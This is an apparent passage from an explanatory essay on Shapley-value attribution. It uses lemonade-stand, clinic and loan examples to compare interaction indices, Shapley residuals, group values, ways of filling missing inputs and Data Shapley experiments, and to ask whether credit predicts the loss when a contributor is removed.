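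The reply works best when there is a payout to divide. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, trace the efficiency axiom to a setting in which people cooperate because no other arrangement would produce more, so it makes sense to pay out exactly what they produce together. The features of a machine-learning model don't choose to cooperate and aren't paid, so anyone dividing a prediction among them needs another reason for the parts to sum to the whole.

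A fair share of the money is also a poor guide to anything else. If the friends adopt the Shapley division because it is fair, then 120 dollars is what You should be paid. It isn't meant as a prediction of what would happen if You left.

### Measuring how pairs interact

Sceptics who don't want to divide the joint surpluses can report the interactions themselves. The simplest measure starts from what two people add to each other. Without Liam, Emma adds 20 dollars to an empty stand and 60 when You are there, so your presence raises her contribution by 40. With Liam there, it raises her contribution by 160, from 20 to 180. The interaction index averages these differences over all the groups that the pair could join:

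$$I(i,j) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!} \left[ v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T) \right]$$

With three contributors, both weights are 1/2, so the index is (40 + 160)/2 = 100 dollars for You and Emma, and 120 dollars for You and Liam. It is 60 dollars for Emma and Liam, because their interaction is zero without You and 120 dollars with You. A positive index means that two people are complements on average, and a negative one means they are substitutes.

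According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Owen first proposed the index for pairs, and others rediscovered it twenty years later. Michel Grabisch then extended it to larger groups. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999), Roubens and Grabisch derived it from linearity, symmetry, a condition on dummy players and a recursive axiom. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) explains that the recursive axiom defines a group's interaction as the interaction of all but one member when that member is present, minus the same interaction when that member is absent. For the three friends, that is 160 − 40 = 120. Fujimoto and colleagues considered this axiom too "tailor-made" and replaced it with a condition on groups that act like a single player because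 their members achieve nothing unless all of them are present.

In terms of joint surpluses, the index for a group $S$ is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{\Delta(T)}{|T| - |S| + 1}$$

For a single contributor, the interaction index is the Shapley value. In *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens prove that the indices for all groups together contain the same information as the table of worths, and give formulas for converting between them. With three contributors, these formulas imply that the effect of removing one contributor equals their Shapley value, plus half of each pair index that includes them, plus a sixth of the index for all three.

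| | Credit | Half of the pair indices | A sixth of the three-way index | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 120 | 110 | 20 | 250 |
| Emma | 80 | 80 | 20 | 180 |
| Liam | 80 | 90 | 20 | 190 |

The pair indices thus supply most of what someone would need to get from credit to loss.

Indices for larger groups are harder to interpret. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) points out that in voting games, the sign of the index for a group of three switches back and forth as the number of members needed to win grows. The three friends can illustrate this by voting on the recipe.

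| Votes needed | Index for each pair | Index for all three |
|---|---|---|
| One | −0.5 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | −2 |
| Three | 0.5 | 1 |

The index for all three voters is 1 both when every vote is essential and when any one vote is enough, although these are opposite cases. With majority voting, the index for a pair is zero even though the effect of each vote depends on the other. The two voters are complements if the third votes against the recipe and substitutes if the third votes for it, and these effects cancel in the average.

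The indices also do not add up to the total. Some other measures do, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes them as ways to distribute the worth of the full group over coalitions instead of players. The Shapley–Taylor index is one example. If the friends use it for individuals and pairs only, each person keeps their solo worth, and the pairs get 80 dollars (you and Emma), 100 (you and Liam) and 40 (Emma and Liam). The solo and pair amounts together sum to 280, but only because the index splits the 120 dollars that need all three friends equally among the three pairs. A sceptic who objects to splitting a surplus equally among people has the same reason to object to splitting it equally among pairs.

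### How far a game is from an additive one

Another option is to keep one number per contributor and report with it how badly an additive model fits that contributor. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to measure this. It represents the coalitions as corners of a cube, draws an edge between two coalitions that differ by one person, and labels the edge with that person's marginal contribution.

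The method is easiest to follow on a day when only You and Emma are available. To find the residual for You, we keep the amounts You add and replace those Emma adds with zeros. Then we look for the game whose marginal contributions have the smallest sum of squared differences from these figures.

| Step | Target | Closest game | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| You join nobody | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| You join Emma | 70 | 60 | 10 |
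| Emma joins nobody | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Emma joins You | 0 | 10 | −10 |

In the closest game, you and Emma together are worth 50 dollars, which equals your Shapley value when you two are the only contributors. The last column shows the Shapley residual. If you added the same amount to every coalition, some game would fit the targets perfectly, and your residual would be zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that all contributors' residuals are zero if and only if the game is additive.

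Dividing the length of a residual (the square root of its summed squares) by the length of the marginal contributions makes residuals comparable. For You, the result is 20/76, or about 0.26. When Liam is available too, the figures are 0.44 for You, 0.50 for Emma and 0.53 for Liam. Emma and Liam have the same credit, but the additive picture fits Liam slightly worse.

*Shapley Residuals* gives an example where the warning matters. A small decision tree predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For a light reading of 320 at hour 10, the tree's expected prediction depends on what one knows:

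| Known | Predicted probability that the office is occupied |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 |
| Light only | 0.40 |
| Hour only | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.01 |

Learning the light level raises the prediction by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The Shapley value of light is the average of these two effects, −0.04, which makes light look almost irrelevant. But someone who knew the hour and ignored the light would predict 0.25 instead of 0.01. Light has a large residual here, so a user would know not to trust the small share.

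A large residual doesn't show which contributors interact or whether they are complements or substitutes. Residuals for groups help a little in finding which ones interact. In a model that computes $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, each feature has a Shapley value of 1 when all three features equal 1 and each has an average of zero. The residual is zero for $x_1$ but nonzero for $x_2$ and for $x_3$. It is also zero for $x_2$ and $x_3$ as a pair, which shows that these two interact only with each other. Kumar and colleagues had not tested whether using residuals as warnings helps people make better decisions, and they noted that practitioners might find residuals hard to understand.

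### Credit for groups

Kępczyński and Skibski start from an example in which individual credit doesn't show a difference between groups. A and B produce one unit of good together, C and D produce another, and no other cooperation is possible. All four have a Shapley value of 1/2, but removing A and B destroys one unit, whereas removing A and C destroys both.

Their Union Shapley value uses the potential, the number that falls by a person's Shapley value when that person leaves. The value of a group is the amount by which the potential falls when the whole group leaves:

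$$US_S(v) = P(N, v) - P(N \setminus S, v) = \sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \frac{\Delta(T)}{|T|}$$

In the example, the two units each add 1/2 to the potential, for a total of 1. Removing A and B reduces the potential to 1/2, while removing A and C reduces it to zero.

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of Shapley values | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction index | 1 | 0 |
| Union Shapley value | 1/2 | 1 |
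| Units lost if both leave | 1 | 2 |

The interaction index gives the pair A and C a score of zero because they don't work together, although losing both does the most damage. The Union Shapley value ranks the two pairs correctly but doesn't equal the number of units lost.

Kępczyński and Skibski prove that, among group values that agree with the Shapley value for individuals, theirs is the only one that can be written as the fall in some function of the game when the group leaves. It is also the only one with balanced contributions between groups, which means that if either of two groups leaves, the value of the other changes by the same amount, counting only the members who remain if the groups overlap. These results are a good reason to use the measure if one has already accepted the Shapley value, but they don't make it a measure of loss. For a single person it equals the Shapley value,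 so it still gives Emma and Liam the same value.

At the lemonade stand, the differences between the measures are large:

| Group | Summed credit | Union Shapley value | Loss if all leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and Emma | 200 | 140 | 270 |
| You and Liam | 200 | 130 | 260 |
| Emma and Liam | 160 | 120 | 250 |
| All three | 280 | 150 | 280 |

Summed credit is the same for the first two pairs, while the Union Shapley value ranks all three pairs in the order of their losses. But its values are further from the actual losses than summed credit. For a pair, the Union Shapley value equals the summed credit minus an overlap. For You and Emma, the overlap is 60 dollars, the amount of credit either of you would lose if the other left.

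### Ignoring negative interactions

Chang and colleagues' method still gives each contributor one number but does not satisfy efficiency. They first rewrite the Shapley value as a person's solo worth plus a weighted sum of their interactions with everyone else. For You, the solo worth is 30 dollars, the interactions at an empty stand add (40 + 60)/3, and those with a third person present add (160 + 180)/6, for a total of 120 dollars.

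In a convex game, all these interactions are zero or positive. In other games, some are negative, often because contributors duplicate each other's work. Negative interactions reduce the Shapley value. Since the efficiency axiom fixes the total, contributors who could each have produced a lot must share a small amount. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of four, in which only the best member of each group counts. In the first group, contributors 1 to 3 can produce 1 unit each and contributor 4 can produce 4. In the second, contributors 5 to 7 can produce 6 each and contributor 8 can produce 7. The total is 4 + 7 = 11.

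| | Contributor 4 | Contributor 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Solo worth | 4 | 7 |
| Shapley value | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Chang and colleagues' rule | 4 | 7 |
| Removal effect | 3 | 1 |

Chang and colleagues find it counterintuitive that contributor 8, who can produce the most, gets less than contributor 4. Their rule, Aggregated Positive Interactions, replaces every negative interaction with zero. In this example no interaction is positive, so each contributor gets the value they produce alone.

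Whether the Shapley value undervalues contributor 8 depends on how the number will be used. If contributor 8 leaves, someone else in the group can produce 6, so the loss is only 1. The Shapley value ranks these two contributors in the same order as the losses from removing them, and the new rule reverses that order. The new shares also sum to 32, almost three times what the eight contributors produce, so nobody could use them to divide a payment.

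The rule also violates additivity. For the firm with two suppliers, it gives 66.7 dollars to A and 33.3 to each supplier. The special order adds 33.3 for each of the three. Each supplier therefore gets 66.7 in total if the firm settles the contracts separately, but only 50 if it combines them, because combining them removes the negative interaction between the suppliers.

A rule like this may still suit some purposes, such as finding the parts of an input that a model could rely on. When a language model trained to recognise opinions was given a film review containing the phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", approximate Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", whereas the new rule highlighted the whole phrase. On images, the new rule's scores were concentrated in fewer regions than those of the methods it was compared with, although KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate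 Shapley values, sometimes did better on the numerical tests. Those tests measured a model's output after adding the 30% of image patches with the highest scores or deleting the 30% with the lowest. Neither test deleted the patches with the highest scores, so the results don't show how much the output would fall without them.

### How many numbers to report

A sceptic could avoid all these choices by reporting every joint surplus. With $n$ contributors, there are $2^n - 1$ of them.

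| Contributors | Credit and removal effect for each | Indices for individuals and pairs | All joint surpluses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 210 | 1,048,575 |

Seven numbers are easy to read, but few people would read a thousand. Calculating the numbers can be impossible even when there are few enough to read. Shapley residuals also require the worth of every coalition, which Kumar and colleagues consider practical for at most 20 to 30 features.

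Stopping at pairs avoids most of the computation, but it can miss large surpluses in bigger groups. Delbianco and Tohmé found large surpluses for groups of up to five features in a model that forecasts retail orders. More detail can also make people's judgements worse. Kumar and colleagues' 2020 critique cites an experiment in which people who could see more of a model's inner workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

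Many decisions require much less than the full list. If the friends are deciding whether to replace Liam, they need to know that the stand earns 280 dollars with him and 90 without him. They don't need to know how You and Emma interact, or how much of the 280 dollars was due to Liam. The sceptic's argument rules out a single number for how much each person caused, but it doesn't rule out the removal effect, which is also one number per contributor.

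## Who counts as a contributor and what their absence means

The lemonade stand earns 90 dollars without Liam only if nobody takes his place. With a replacement, it would earn more, so losing him would cost less. His share of the credit would change too, because the Shapley value uses the same table of worths. Before applying an axiom, someone has to decide who the contributors are and what happens when one is absent.

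### A partner with a veto

Suppose Alice and Bob can earn 300 dollars together and nothing apart, so the Shapley value gives them 150 each. Bob then agrees with Carol that neither will work without the other. Carol brings no skill or money, but earning the 300 dollars now requires all three, so each gets 100. Bob and Carol together get 200 dollars for the same work that earned Bob 150. Bob's own share is smaller, but he can charge Carol 75 dollars for bringing her in, which leaves him with 175 and her with 25.

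*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies the same trick in markets for training data, where one provider can register under several names. If the venture needs every name on Bob's side, the shares are as follows.

| Names on Bob's side | Alice | Bob's side | Gain from the last name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | – |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
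| 3 | 75 | 225 | 25 |
| 4 | 60 | 240 | 15 |

If each extra name cost 20 dollars to set up, Bob would stop at three. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both follow the Shapley value in every reported game and make splitting into extra names unprofitable.

Critics see a flaw in the Shapley value here, because Bob's side contributes exactly what Bob contributed before, and nobody should gain by restricting their own options. Defenders answer that the critics' table is wrong, because Carol does no work and Alice and Bob can still earn 300 dollars without her. With that figure in the table, she is a null player and gets nothing.

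The critics can make the veto physical. Suppose Bob locks his tools in a vault that only Carol's key opens. Alice and Bob now really can't earn anything without her, so writing 300 in their row would be false.

There are two games, one before the agreement and one after it, and the axioms don't determine which one to use. The example shows that Alice shouldn't promise to accept the Shapley division of whatever game Bob sets up, though it doesn't show an error in how the Shapley value divides either game. If she insists on using the table from before the agreement, she keeps her 150 dollars, but she can only do this if she knows what Bob did.

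Switching to another rule helps only partly. Basteck and Huettner showed that an equal split resists this kind of manipulation when the set of contributors is fixed. When it isn't, Bob can gain 50 dollars under an equal split just by bringing Carol along, even without a veto. The Banzhaf index gives each of the three 75 dollars, so Bob's side still gets 150, but 75 dollars remain unassigned. The joint removal effect of Bob's side is 300 dollars however many names it uses, but calculating it requires knowing which names belong together.

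Burnat and Davidson group names that seem to belong to one provider, then apply the Shapley value, or another semivalue, to the groups. In tests on artificial data, providers who submitted copies or near-copies under extra names collected 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times with grouping. Similar examples can reveal copies, but they can't reveal a provider who submits different data under each name. Detecting that requires other evidence, such as linked accounts.

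### Merging two contributors

Contributors can also merge. In the firm with two suppliers, the suppliers have 33.3 dollars of credit between them. If they merge, they split the 100 dollars equally with A, so their combined credit rises to 50 dollars. At the lemonade stand, merging lowers the contributors' combined credit.

| Who merges | Summed credit if separate | Credit if merged |
|---|---|---|
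| The two suppliers | 33.3 | 50 |
| A and one supplier | 83.3 | 100 |
| You and Emma | 200 | 180 |
| You and Liam | 200 | 180 |
| Emma and Liam | 160 | 140 |

In *The Shapley Group Value*, Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014) propose valuing a group by replacing it with a single player and calculating that player's Shapley value. The last column shows these values.

With three contributors, the whole difference comes from the three-way surplus. Two separate people get two thirds of it, while a merged pair gets half. Merging therefore costs the friends a sixth of 120 dollars, and it gains the suppliers a sixth of 100 because their three-way surplus is negative. Flores and colleagues cite a more general result by the economist Ilya Segal: two people gain by merging if outsiders make them less complementary, and lose if outsiders make them more complementary. You and Emma add 40 dollars to each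 other's contributions without Liam and 160 with him, so the two of you do better apart.

The group value for Bob and Carol is 150 dollars, which cancels the gain from the veto. One of its conditions is that in a game where everybody is needed, a group counts as one representative, however many members it has. Flores and colleagues show that if a group's share in such games is instead proportional to its size, the same argument gives the sum of the individual Shapley values, 200 dollars. The dispute about Bob and Carol is therefore about whether a group should count once or once for each member.

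### Replacing Liam

Even with a fixed list of contributors, "without Liam" can mean several things. He might stay at home, or he might come and do nothing. The stand presumably earns 90 dollars either way, unless by coming he takes a place that someone else would have filled.

Suppose instead that Emma's cousin would stand in for Liam, unpaid, whenever at least one of the other two is there, and that she would add half of what he would add to the same people. Liam adds 190 dollars to You and Emma, so she would add 95, and the stand would earn 185.

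| | You | Emma | Liam | Liam's removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces Liam | 120 | 80 | 80 | 190 |
| The cousin replaces Liam | 146.67 | 91.67 | 41.67 | 95 |

The three friends did the same work in both cases, and the cousin stayed at home. Her availability still halves Liam's removal effect and nearly halves his credit.

Anyone deciding whether to do without Liam should take the cousin into account, since the loss would be 95 dollars. It is less clear that she should affect how the friends divide the till. Emma could argue that Liam was easy to replace, and Liam could answer that the cousin didn't carry any sugar.

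### Contributors who threaten to do harm

Suppose Greg can't help with the lemonade but threatens to smash the stand unless the friends include him. He is a null player if his absence means that he is somewhere else. But if it means that he carries out the threat, no group can earn anything without him, so every joint surplus depends on him as well. The Shapley value then gives Greg 93.33 dollars, You 78.33, Liam 55 and Emma 53.33, and Greg's removal effect is the full 280 dollars.

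One answer is to draw up the table as if nobody would destroy anything just to get paid, because giving in to extortion invites more of it. Some people who could do harm may still deserve credit. A neighbor might mow his lawn every morning for his own reasons and drive customers away with the noise. If he agrees to mow in the evening, he gives something up for the stand, so some credit seems reasonable. Greg and the neighbor could produce identical tables of worths, so someone has to tell them apart before applying the rule.

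Game theory first treated absent players as hostile. Its founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, defined a coalition's worth as the total it can guarantee even if everyone else works against it. *Cooperative strategic games* gives a two-player example of the trouble this causes. If the first player cooperates, the second can choose whether the first gets 1 and the second gets 5, or the first gets 2 and the second gets 4. If the first player refuses, both get nothing. The players can also pay each other, so together they have 6 to divide.

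The first player can guarantee 1 by cooperating. The second can't guarantee anything, because the first might refuse. With worths of 1 and 0 for the players individually and 6 for the pair, the Shapley values are 3.5 and 2.5. But these worths depend on the first player cooperating in one calculation and refusing in the other. They also leave out what a player loses by refusing. Shapley saw this difficulty in 1953, and Harsanyi later proposed a correction in which each side chooses one threat, evaluated by the difference between the two players' payoffs.

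| How the players treat a refusal | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody believes the threat | 1 | 5 |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's worths | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Harsanyi's correction | 3 | 3 |
| Harsanyi's correction, if the second player can make a refusal cost the first 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives each group of players the same worth even when the refusal starts to hurt the player who refuses, so the Shapley division based on those worths doesn't change either. *Cooperative strategic games* calls the step from the players' possible actions to a table of worths "arbitrary".

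### Filling in a missing input

The same choice arises when the contributors are the inputs of a machine-learning model. Most models can't run with a blank, so an absent input needs a value. Analysts can fill it in independently of the known inputs, for example by drawing a value at random from the whole dataset, or conditionally, using only cases that match the known inputs.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows how much this matters with a model that takes two inputs, $x$ and $y$, but outputs $y^2$ regardless of $x$. In almost all the data, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, equally often. In one very rare case, both are 5, so the output is 25.

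| Inputs known | Expected prediction, independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $x$ only | 2.5 | 25 |
| $y$ only | 25 | 25 |
| Both | 25 | 25 |
| Shapley value of $x$ | 0 | 11.25 |
| Shapley value of $y$ | 22.5 | 11.25 |

With conditional filling, either input is enough to identify the rare case, so $x$ gets half the credit although the model never uses it. The two inputs are perfect substitutes, so removing either one alone has no effect. With independent filling, the game is additive and each input's removal effect equals its credit. Whether an input's credit differs from its removal effect therefore depends on how missing inputs are filled in.

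Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model uses three of its ten inputs, yet conditional filling gave credit to the other seven. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, each input alone identifies that patient, and all ten get equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to give absent inputs the values of a comparison case, which someone has to choose. For a rejected loan applicant, the comparison could have the same age, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change.

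"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" concludes that having so many versions of the Shapley value makes its uniqueness theorem meaningless for explaining models. That goes a little too far, since the theorem still gives one division of credit for each table of coalition values, though it can't determine which table to use.

Researchers had disagreed about missing inputs before, but this paper and the 2020 critique by Kumar and colleagues made the choice of how to fill them in central to the case against Shapley explanations. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". Conditional filling can help detect discrimination by revealing that a model relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic, but it makes the shares depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose a score rises by 100 points only when A and B are both known, and a third input, C, is always identical to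 B. If the analyst lists all three, the table is the same as for the firm with two suppliers, and B gets 16.7 points. If the analyst leaves out C, B gets 50. Two audits of effectively the same model would then disagree by a factor of three about B's influence.

Independent filling avoids crediting unused inputs, but it feeds the model impossible cases. If one input is always the product of two others, drawing it at random breaks that relationship and produces a case unlike any the model was trained on. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations made them look fair.

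Researchers haven't settled on one way to remove an input. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* lists 15 Shapley-based methods that use nine ways between them, including retraining the model without the input. Sarpong and Commey think the definition of worth is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based explanation, and they want every paper to state the definition it uses.

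### Absence as a causal intervention

A third approach is based on what would happen if someone changed the known inputs in the real world. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) defines the worth of a set of inputs as the expected outcome after an intervention that sets them to their observed values. Of the remaining variables, only those that these inputs influence change in response.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with salaries that depend on age, education and seniority. To put numbers on this example, suppose a firm pays 30,000 dollars, plus 10,000 for a degree, 20,000 for a senior post and 10,000 for being over 40. Half the staff have a degree and half are over 40, but three quarters of the graduates are over 40. A degree raises the chance of a senior post from 20% to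 60% at any age. The average salary is 48,000 dollars. If we know only that someone has a degree, the three methods give different answers.

| Method | Chance of being over 40 | Chance of a senior post | Expected salary | Worth of the degree alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 40% | 53,000 | 5,000 |
| Conditional | 75% | 60% | 59,500 | 11,500 |
| Causal | 50% | 60% | 57,000 | 9,000 |

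Independent filling leaves out the effect of a degree on getting senior posts. Conditional filling includes this effect but also raises the person's age, which getting a degree does not cause. The causal method includes only the effect on senior posts. It requires a causal diagram and data sufficient to estimate the effects. Parafita and colleagues make the calculation more practical by training one causal model for use with every coalition, but they still assume that the diagram is known.

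Causal methods also differ in which inputs they credit. Parafita and colleagues' version gives a symptom no credit for a disease, however useful it is for diagnosis, because the symptom doesn't cause the disease. Another version explains the model's prediction instead of the disease, so a symptom can get credit. According to *cc-Shapley* (2026), that version can wrongly assign negative relevance to an input that helps the model only by correcting for a disturbance in another input.

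Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, replace a cause with the value it would normally have had. Suppose a forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen. If absence means having none, each gets half the credit. If absence means the normal value, lightning gets almost all the credit, because oxygen is normally present and lightning is not, so giving oxygen its normal value changes nothing.

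### What an agreed table settles

Agreeing on who the contributors are and what their absence means settles several of these disputes. It determines whether Carol is a null player, whether Greg gets nothing or 93.33 dollars, and what share the unused input gets. Part of the argument about donors is also about whom to count, since Ord proposes sharing credit only among people who are still deciding. If the agreed game is additive, little disagreement remains.

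The friends at the lemonade stand can agree on all seven figures and still disagree about whether shares should add up across games, whether an equal split of a joint surplus is fair, and whether a decision should be based on a friend's share or on the loss if that friend leaves.

People may also have good reasons to use different tables for different purposes. The friends could leave the cousin out when they divide the till, which gives Liam 80 dollars, but count her when they work out what they would lose without him, which gives 95 dollars. The two figures are close only because they come from different tables.

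## Tests of whether credit predicts the loss on removal

The lemonade stand has large interactions by design. Finding out how large they are elsewhere requires removing contributors and measuring the effect. This is convenient in machine learning, because researchers can delete training examples, retrain the model and compare the results, thousands of times if necessary.

Two theorems, one about a model's inputs and the other about its training data, limit what anyone can infer from credit alone. Li and colleagues point out that both rely on the fact that an additive rule gives the same shares to many different games.

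### Small changes to one input

A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether the scores that explanation methods give to a model's inputs can answer questions like this. Their theorem covers any method with two properties. First, the scores must sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which is the efficiency axiom. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score must depend only on that input's function. The paper calls this second property "linearity", although it concerns models without interactions rather than sums of games. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope between a baseline case and the case being explained.

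The difficulty appears even in a model with a single input. Suppose a bank scores applicants by income alone, one applicant scores 0.6, and the average score is 0.5. Income must then get the whole difference of 0.1 as its credit. The credit is the same whether the score rises, falls or stays flat just above the applicant's current income, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a raise would help.

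Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any local behaviour, some model has both. They measure how often a user detects a given behaviour when it is present and how often the user correctly rules it out when it is absent. In the worst case over all models, these two rates add up to at most 100%, which a user could also achieve by tossing a coin, with 50% for each.

The theorem applies only if the input can vary around the case in question, some of the comparison cases lie outside that range, and the possible models include functions made of a few linear pieces, as the class of neural networks does. It does not apply when we know that the model is linear.

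In the bank's model, credit and removal effect agree, although the theorem itself is not a statement about removal. If income is unknown, the expected score drops from 0.6 to 0.5, a loss of 0.1. That number does not answer a question about a small change in income. A Shapley value near zero can be misread in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in which Shapley values close to zero were taken to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results.

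Because a worst case may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They trained ten networks per dataset, took 20 test cases and moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether the scores predicted both which direction would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on both questions. Simpler methods based on the model's local behaviour did better on some tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with the input changed, which answers the question directly.

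These experiments don't show how SHAP would perform if whole inputs were missing. When Delbianco and Tohmé deleted features from their forecaster of retail orders, deleting them in order of Shapley value did change the predictions more than deleting them in random order.

### Equal credit, different losses

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved the theorem about training data in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. In Data Shapley, the contributors are training examples or the people who supply them, and the worth of a set is usually the accuracy of a model trained on it. Practitioners often keep the examples with the highest Shapley values and drop the rest.

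An example adapted from Wang and colleagues has three clinics that supply a model's training data. The test set has equal numbers of three kinds of case, A, B and C, and the model gets a case right if its training data include that kind. In one scenario, each clinic has data on a different kind. In the other, clinics 1 and 2 both have data on A and B, and clinic 3 has data on C. Each clinic gets a third of the credit in both scenarios.

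| Clinics removed | Summed credit, either world | Loss, different data | Loss, overlapping data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Someone who sees only the credit can't tell which column of losses applies. The theorem generalises this to any list of Shapley values and any two sets of training data. In one game with those values, the first set is at least as good as the second, and in another it is worse. A rule that chooses between the sets using only the Shapley values therefore does no better than guessing in the worst case.

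Wang and colleagues extend the result to other measures, including the Banzhaf index and leave-one-out values, which are removal effects. The extension to leave-one-out values needs some care because, by definition, they show which of two examples causes the greater loss when removed alone. They fail to predict the loss when several examples are removed together. In the overlapping clinics example, clinics 1 and 2 each have a removal effect of zero, but removing both reduces accuracy by two thirds.

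### When Shapley values choose good data

The theorem's main condition is that the user knows only the values. People who train models usually know more, and accuracy doesn't vary arbitrarily from one training set to another.

Wang and colleagues prove that choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values gives the best set of a given size under certain conditions. Suppose some examples have wrong labels, and replacing any of them with a correctly labelled one never makes the model worse, whatever other data it has. The method is then optimal when the number of examples chosen equals the number that are correctly labelled. It is optimal for every size if the worth of a set depends only on the sum of fixed weights, one per example, and never falls as that sum rises. Some simple classifiers meet this second condition when worth is measured by whether they classify a single test item correctly,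 because the training examples in effect vote on the answer.

Their experiments fit this account. Using logistic regression, they estimated Shapley values from 40,000 trained models per dataset and compared the examples with the highest values against 50,000 random selections of the same size. On clean data, the Shapley selection was slightly better or worse than the average random one. When they flipped many of the labels, it matched or beat the best random selection they found. Shapley values were useful for separating bad data from good, but not for choosing among good data.

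Credit can rank contributors correctly without predicting how much is lost when they are removed. Suppose five training examples vote for the right answer and any three are enough to produce it. Each has a fifth of the credit, and choosing examples by credit works perfectly. Yet removing one or two of them has no effect, while removing three loses the right answer entirely.

### Keeping the test items apart

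Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace the failures on clean data to a step that relies on additivity. Accuracy is an average over test items, so by additivity a training example's value for accuracy is the average of its values for the individual items, and that average does not show which items the example helps with.

When the clinics overlap, clinics 1 and 2 each get half the credit for A and half for B, while clinic 3 gets all the credit for C. Suppose there is only room for data from two clinics.

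| Clinics kept | Credit for A | Credit for B | Credit for C | Average | Score with diminishing returns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1.50 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1.75 | 1 |

The choices have the same average credit, although one gets a third of the test set wrong. Tian and colleagues' method, NASH, applies a curve with diminishing returns to the credit for each test item before adding the results. In the table, half of the credit for an item counts as 0.5 and all of it counts as 0.75. This favours clinics 1 and 3, because extra credit for A and B counts for less than some credit for C.

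Tian and colleagues also show why the credit for a single test item is more informative. They assume that each training example either never hurts or never helps the model on that item. The model then probably gets the item right if the credits of its training examples add up to more than some threshold. They report that real training examples seldom violate the assumption.

In the main experiments, which included fine-tuning the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B, NASH chose better data than ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size. It also worked better with Shapley or Banzhaf values than with leave-one-out values. So the Shapley values contained useful information, much of which disappeared when they were averaged over the test set. But the experiments compare ways of choosing data and don't test whether summed credit predicts how much accuracy would be lost.

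### Predicting the effect of removing data

Other researchers have tested such predictions directly, though mostly with measures of credit other than Shapley values. For *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small neural networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training photos. For each test photo, they then fitted an additive game to the results, with one weight per training photo, to predict the model's margin, which is its score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one.

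Next, they removed between 10 and 1,280 photos from the full training set, retrained, and compared the change in the margin with the sum of the removed photos' weights. They chose some sets of photos for being most similar to the test photo and others for having the largest or most negative weights. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.96, and it was 0.90 on a second dataset of satellite images.

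The weights also helped to find small sets of training photos on which a prediction depended. For about half of the 300 test photos, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training photos (0.5% of the data) was enough to make the model misclassify the test photo. For a fifth of the 300, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Retraining without the chosen set confirmed that removing it was enough in over 90% of cases.

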